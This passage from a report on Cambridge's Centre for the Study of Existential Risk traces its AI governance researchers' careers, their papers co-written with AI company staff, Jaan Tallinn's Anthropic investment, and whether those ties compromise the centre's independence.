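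At CSER he also studied cases in which countries had held back from developing a technology, and led a submission to the government on its National Resilience Strategy. In 2023 he published a long literature review that organised research on governing advanced AI by the problems it addressed and the solutions it proposed. Oxford University Press published his book *Architectures of Global AI Governance* in 2025. Its subject is close to that of his doctorate, so it probably draws more on his work in Copenhagen than on his work at CSER.

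### "Plan B" and treaties for AI agents

The idea Maas most clearly developed at CSER was what he called "Plan-B global governance for AI". He asked what the world should do if countries can't agree on comprehensive rules for dangerous AI in the coming decades. He was just as interested in what would happen if they did agree, because advances in technology can make a treaty useless. For example, a treaty might limit the computing power anyone may use to train a model. If developers then learn to build equally capable models with less computing power, they can obey the treaty and still produce what it was meant to prevent.

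*Treaty-Following AI* (December 2025) deals with a related problem. Treaties bind governments, but a government may increasingly act through AI agents, which could break the rules quickly and without being noticed. The paper proposes building agents that carry out their government's instructions but refuse to do anything a given treaty forbids. Countries would then have to check one another's agents as well as one another's behaviour. Confirming that an agent has this restriction and that nobody has removed it might be as hard as the inspections that arms control already requires. The agent would also have to interpret the treaty, and governments have long disagreed about what treaties mean.

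Maas's concern with arms control is the oldest part of this and predates his time at CSER. His interest in how technology affects international law goes back at least to Copenhagen. CSER gave him time to work on a question he had mostly brought with him, how an agreement can survive technical change, and it became central to his work there. One answer, the proposal about agents, came later with the help of his employer LawAI, which has been developing the broader idea of "law-following AI".

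### Affiliates elsewhere

Some people with looser ties to CSER have also gone into policy research. Elizabeth Seger is a senior policy adviser at the Tony Blair Institute, a London think tank, and was previously a research scholar at GovAI, according to GovAI. Her best-documented tie to CSER is her report with Avin, which Janjeva and colleagues cited in their briefing paper. She worked at GovAI in between, so GovAI may have done more than CSER to prepare her for her current job. The current jobs of three other affiliates, Jaime Sevilla, Rumtin Sepasspour and Cecil Abungu, are unconfirmed.

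## Links between CSER and AI companies

As far as public profiles show, none of CSER's best-known AI researchers has joined a company that builds advanced AI models. The latest confirmed posts of Avin, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Marcoci, Whittlestone and Maas are all at universities or think tanks. Burden comes closest by working at Prolific, but that company recruits people for studies and doesn't build advanced models.

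Someone from CSER may still have joined an AI company, since most of the alumni list is unchecked and public profiles are often out of date. But if AI companies had recruited heavily from CSER, they would probably have hired at least one of the people who led its work on AI.

### Haydn Belfield

Belfield is an obvious hire for a company because he has written several papers with company researchers and advised technology companies while at CSER. He joined the centre in January 2017. According to the University of Oxford's *Haydn Belfield*, he had previously been senior parliamentary researcher to a Labour MP in the shadow cabinet. He had also been the first development director of the Centre for Effective Altruism, which encourages people to use evidence to do as much good as they can.

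He was a researcher and the academic project manager at CSER, which tripled in size while he was there. Most of his more than 50 publications are about AI and security. He has also been working on an Oxford doctorate about the lessons for governing AI from the control of nuclear, biological and cyber weapons. He already knew how politics worked when he arrived at CSER, but seems to have become an AI researcher there.

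CSER still listed him among its full-time staff in January 2025. A year later, *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026) gave his post as research fellow at CFI. He may have moved to CFI, CSER's sister centre, but this affiliation alone doesn't show that he did. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) had already given CFI as his affiliation while he was on CSER's staff. His Oxford profile, still online in May 2026, places him at CSER. Either way, his last confirmed post is in Cambridge.

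### Allan Dafoe

Allan Dafoe has had a formal link to CSER, but the centre didn't train him. As of August 2026 he is director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Allan Dafoe*. Before 2016 he was a professor at Yale, where he studied peace between great powers and how reputation and honour help cause wars. He then became the founding director of GovAI.

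Dafoe was already at Google DeepMind while he was a CSER affiliate. His affiliation gave the centre a senior contact inside the company, though it doesn't show how often anyone used that contact.

Dafoe's job at Google DeepMind covers a lot of what CSER's AI researchers study from outside the company. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he divided it into three parts. Frontier safety includes testing general-purpose models for dangerous abilities, forecasting when such abilities will arrive and planning how to manage the risks. Frontier governance means advising on norms, policies and regulation. Frontier planning looks further ahead, at problems that more powerful AI could bring. Dafoe is well placed to act on any CSER ideas that reach the company, but he could have picked up most of the same ideas at GovAI.

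### Three papers written with company researchers

CSER's best-documented link with AI companies is the research its staff have published with company employees. Three of these papers stand out for their later use. They had 26, 59 and 21 authors, and CSER gives full author lists for the first two.

| Paper | CSER authors | Company authors include |
|---|---|---|
| *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) | Avin, Ó hÉigeartaigh, SJ Beard, Belfield | Jack Clark and Dario Amodei (OpenAI) |
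| *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) | Avin, Belfield, Ó hÉigeartaigh | Miles Brundage and Clark (OpenAI), Ben Laurie (Google) |
| *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) | Avin | Toby Shevlane and Dafoe (Google DeepMind), Jade Leung (OpenAI), Clark (Anthropic) |

Avin, Clark and Dafoe worked on all three papers. Dafoe was at Oxford for the first two and at Google DeepMind for the third, while Clark left OpenAI to help found Anthropic. Brundage led the 2018 paper from Oxford and was at OpenAI by the time of the next. CSER gained contacts at leading companies partly because collaborators from outside CSER moved there.

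*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) examined how people could use AI to threaten digital, physical and political security. It urged researchers to consider misuse before publishing, and suggested that it might sometimes be right to hold back results or limit access to a model. OpenAI did something similar with GPT-2, an early language model. In February 2019 it released only a small version, citing worries about misuse, then released larger versions in stages before publishing the full model in November.

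Clark and Brundage were both at OpenAI by then, so the company knew the paper's ideas. It is less clear whether the precaution was worthwhile, since OpenAI said in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The leading companies later regularly sold access to their models while keeping the models private, but they also had commercial reasons to do so.

**Trustworthy development (2020).** This is the paper for which CSER can claim most credit, because Avin and Belfield were two of its four lead or corresponding authors, according to the University of Oxford. AI companies had been publishing broad ethical principles that nobody could hold them to. *Trustworthy development* called on developers to make specific claims that outsiders could check, and proposed ten ways to make this easier. One was to pay outsiders for finding bias or safety problems. In 2021 Twitter ran a public contest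 with prizes for finding bias in the algorithm that cropped its pictures, and by 2024 Anthropic was paying people who found ways round its models' safeguards. Clark and Amanda Askell, who both co-wrote the paper, were at Anthropic by then, so it plausibly had some influence. But software companies had for decades paid outsiders to find security flaws, and might have extended the practice to AI anyway.

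Other proposals in the paper concerned hardware, such as measuring precisely how much computing power a project uses. These proposals have become more important since 28 July 2026, when leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development. If the United States and China agreed to slow down, each would want proof that the other was complying. For example, a country might have to show that a data centre was only running existing models, not training new ones, without revealing the models.

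In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the hardware engineering firm Amodo traces this field to a "seminal paper" that researchers from OpenAI, Google Research, Stanford, Oxford and Cambridge wrote a month before GPT-3's release. Amodo doesn't name the paper, but the date and institutions fit *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*. The firm is building a pilot system on a rack of AI chips that lets a checker repeat some of the computation to test the operator's claims about it. Another company, Lucid Computing, lets a government-funded team attack its verification methods and publish the failures.

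Amodo has an interest in making its field look well established, and 2020 is a rather late starting point for it. By Amodo's account, the paper called for people to apply existing expertise in computer security, hardware and cryptography to AI. But the firm had no obvious reason to flatter Cambridge. Its praise is good evidence that people building these tools still find the paper useful six years later, though it doesn't establish how much of the field would exist without the paper.

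**Model evaluation (2023).** The third paper proposed that developers test models for dangerous abilities, such as carrying out cyberattacks, and for any tendency to use them harmfully. Developers would then use the results to decide whether to continue training a model and whether to release it. Google DeepMind adopted a similar approach in its Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024, which Dafoe introduced with two colleagues. He told 80,000 Hours that the framework came out of the company's work on dangerous abilities.

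Governments took up testing as well. Belfield cited the paper as one of the sources of a common approach to regulation, in which a government gives extra scrutiny to any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Computing power is a rough proxy for risk, used because developers often discover what a model can do only after training it. The EU's AI Act uses such a threshold, as did President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

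It's hard to give CSER much credit for any of this. Avin was CSER's only author on the paper, and most of his co-authors could have proposed the tests without him. Before the paper came out, OpenAI had let an outside group, the Alignment Research Center, look for dangerous abilities in GPT-4. Google DeepMind's own staff had led the writing, so the company didn't need to learn about the proposal from Cambridge. Avin may have improved the paper a good deal, but there is no way to tell from the byline.

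### Jaan Tallinn's investment in Anthropic

CSER also has a financial tie to Anthropic through Jaan Tallinn, one of the centre's founders. In May 2021 the company announced that he had led its first large funding round, which raised $124 million. Two of Anthropic's founders, Clark and Amodei, had written the 2018 paper with CSER researchers. In January 2025 Tallinn was on the advisory board of CSER, whose researchers study Anthropic's products and policies.

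Tallinn could gain if researchers recommended rules that suited Anthropic better than its competitors. This is a conflict of interest even if he never tries to influence anybody. But an advisory board doesn't normally choose what academics publish, and there is no sign that he has used his position to help the company. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which would have slowed Anthropic as well as its competitors.

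The 2023 paper on model evaluation raises the issue most directly. Avin wrote it with Clark, who worked for the company that Tallinn, a co-founder of Avin's centre, had invested in. The paper listed its authors' employers, so readers could see Clark's interest, but they would have had to find out about Tallinn's investment themselves.

### Do these links compromise CSER's independence?

Researchers who depend on companies for information and co-authors may hesitate to criticise them, even if nobody tells them not to. An academic who wants to be invited to the next project may leave out a recommendation that a co-author's employer would dislike, or may come to see a problem as the company's staff do. Whittlestone avoids a company salary for a similar reason.

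The argument for working with companies is that outsiders who keep their distance may not know enough to be useful. Developers know which tests are practical and learn what their models can do before the public does. Researchers who work with them can find out which proposals would fail and persuade the people who will have to carry out the rest. GPT-2's staged release and the Frontier Safety Framework are the best examples, because in both cases a company did what its own employees had recommended in a paper written with CSER. But these examples also show the argument's limits, because those employees already supported the ideas and a company can drop a voluntary practice whenever it likes.

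One way to look for bias is to check whether researchers with company ties ever propose things that companies would dislike, and Belfield clearly has. He suggested that developers might eventually need a regulator's approval before training their largest models and again before releasing them, and that governments could deny advanced chips to any company that refused to comply. He also explored a partnership between the United States and its allies that would get the newest chips first, and might in time get all of them. Private developers would then have to join it or make do with smaller models. He acknowledged that this would concentrate power further, but pointed out that only four or five giant companies and their partners could afford to train the largest models anyway.

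This paper grew out of *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 report that Belfield had written with Avin and several OpenAI researchers. Working with the company evidently didn't stop him from considering drastic limits on its business. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit co-founded by Tallinn, an Anthropic investor, funded the paper, whose proposals could have ended Anthropic's independence. A single author's work can't settle whether ties to companies influence researchers. The more serious worry is that these ties keep researchers from making some recommendations at all, which would be almost impossible to detect.

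Safety researchers inside companies have a harder time staying independent. *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (DIGITIMES, August 2026) reported that Google was moving a responsibility team of about 90 people out of DeepMind and into the part of the company that handles lobbying and public policy. Some people at Google feared that the team would become less independent and worse at spotting risks in new models. It is unclear whether the change affected Dafoe's group. Google can't reorganise CSER, but academics who rely on contacts inside the company may lose access when those contacts lose influence.

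Cambridge researchers' work with companies now extends to China. Ó hÉigeartaigh led the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) with Zeng Yi of Renmin University. The Chinese government backs the conference, and contributors to the November report included employees of Alibaba Cloud, Ant Group and Baidu. A British academic would otherwise find these companies hard to reach, which strengthens the case for taking part. But the list of contributors includes people who only sent comments, so it is weak evidence of how much the companies shaped the report or learned from it.
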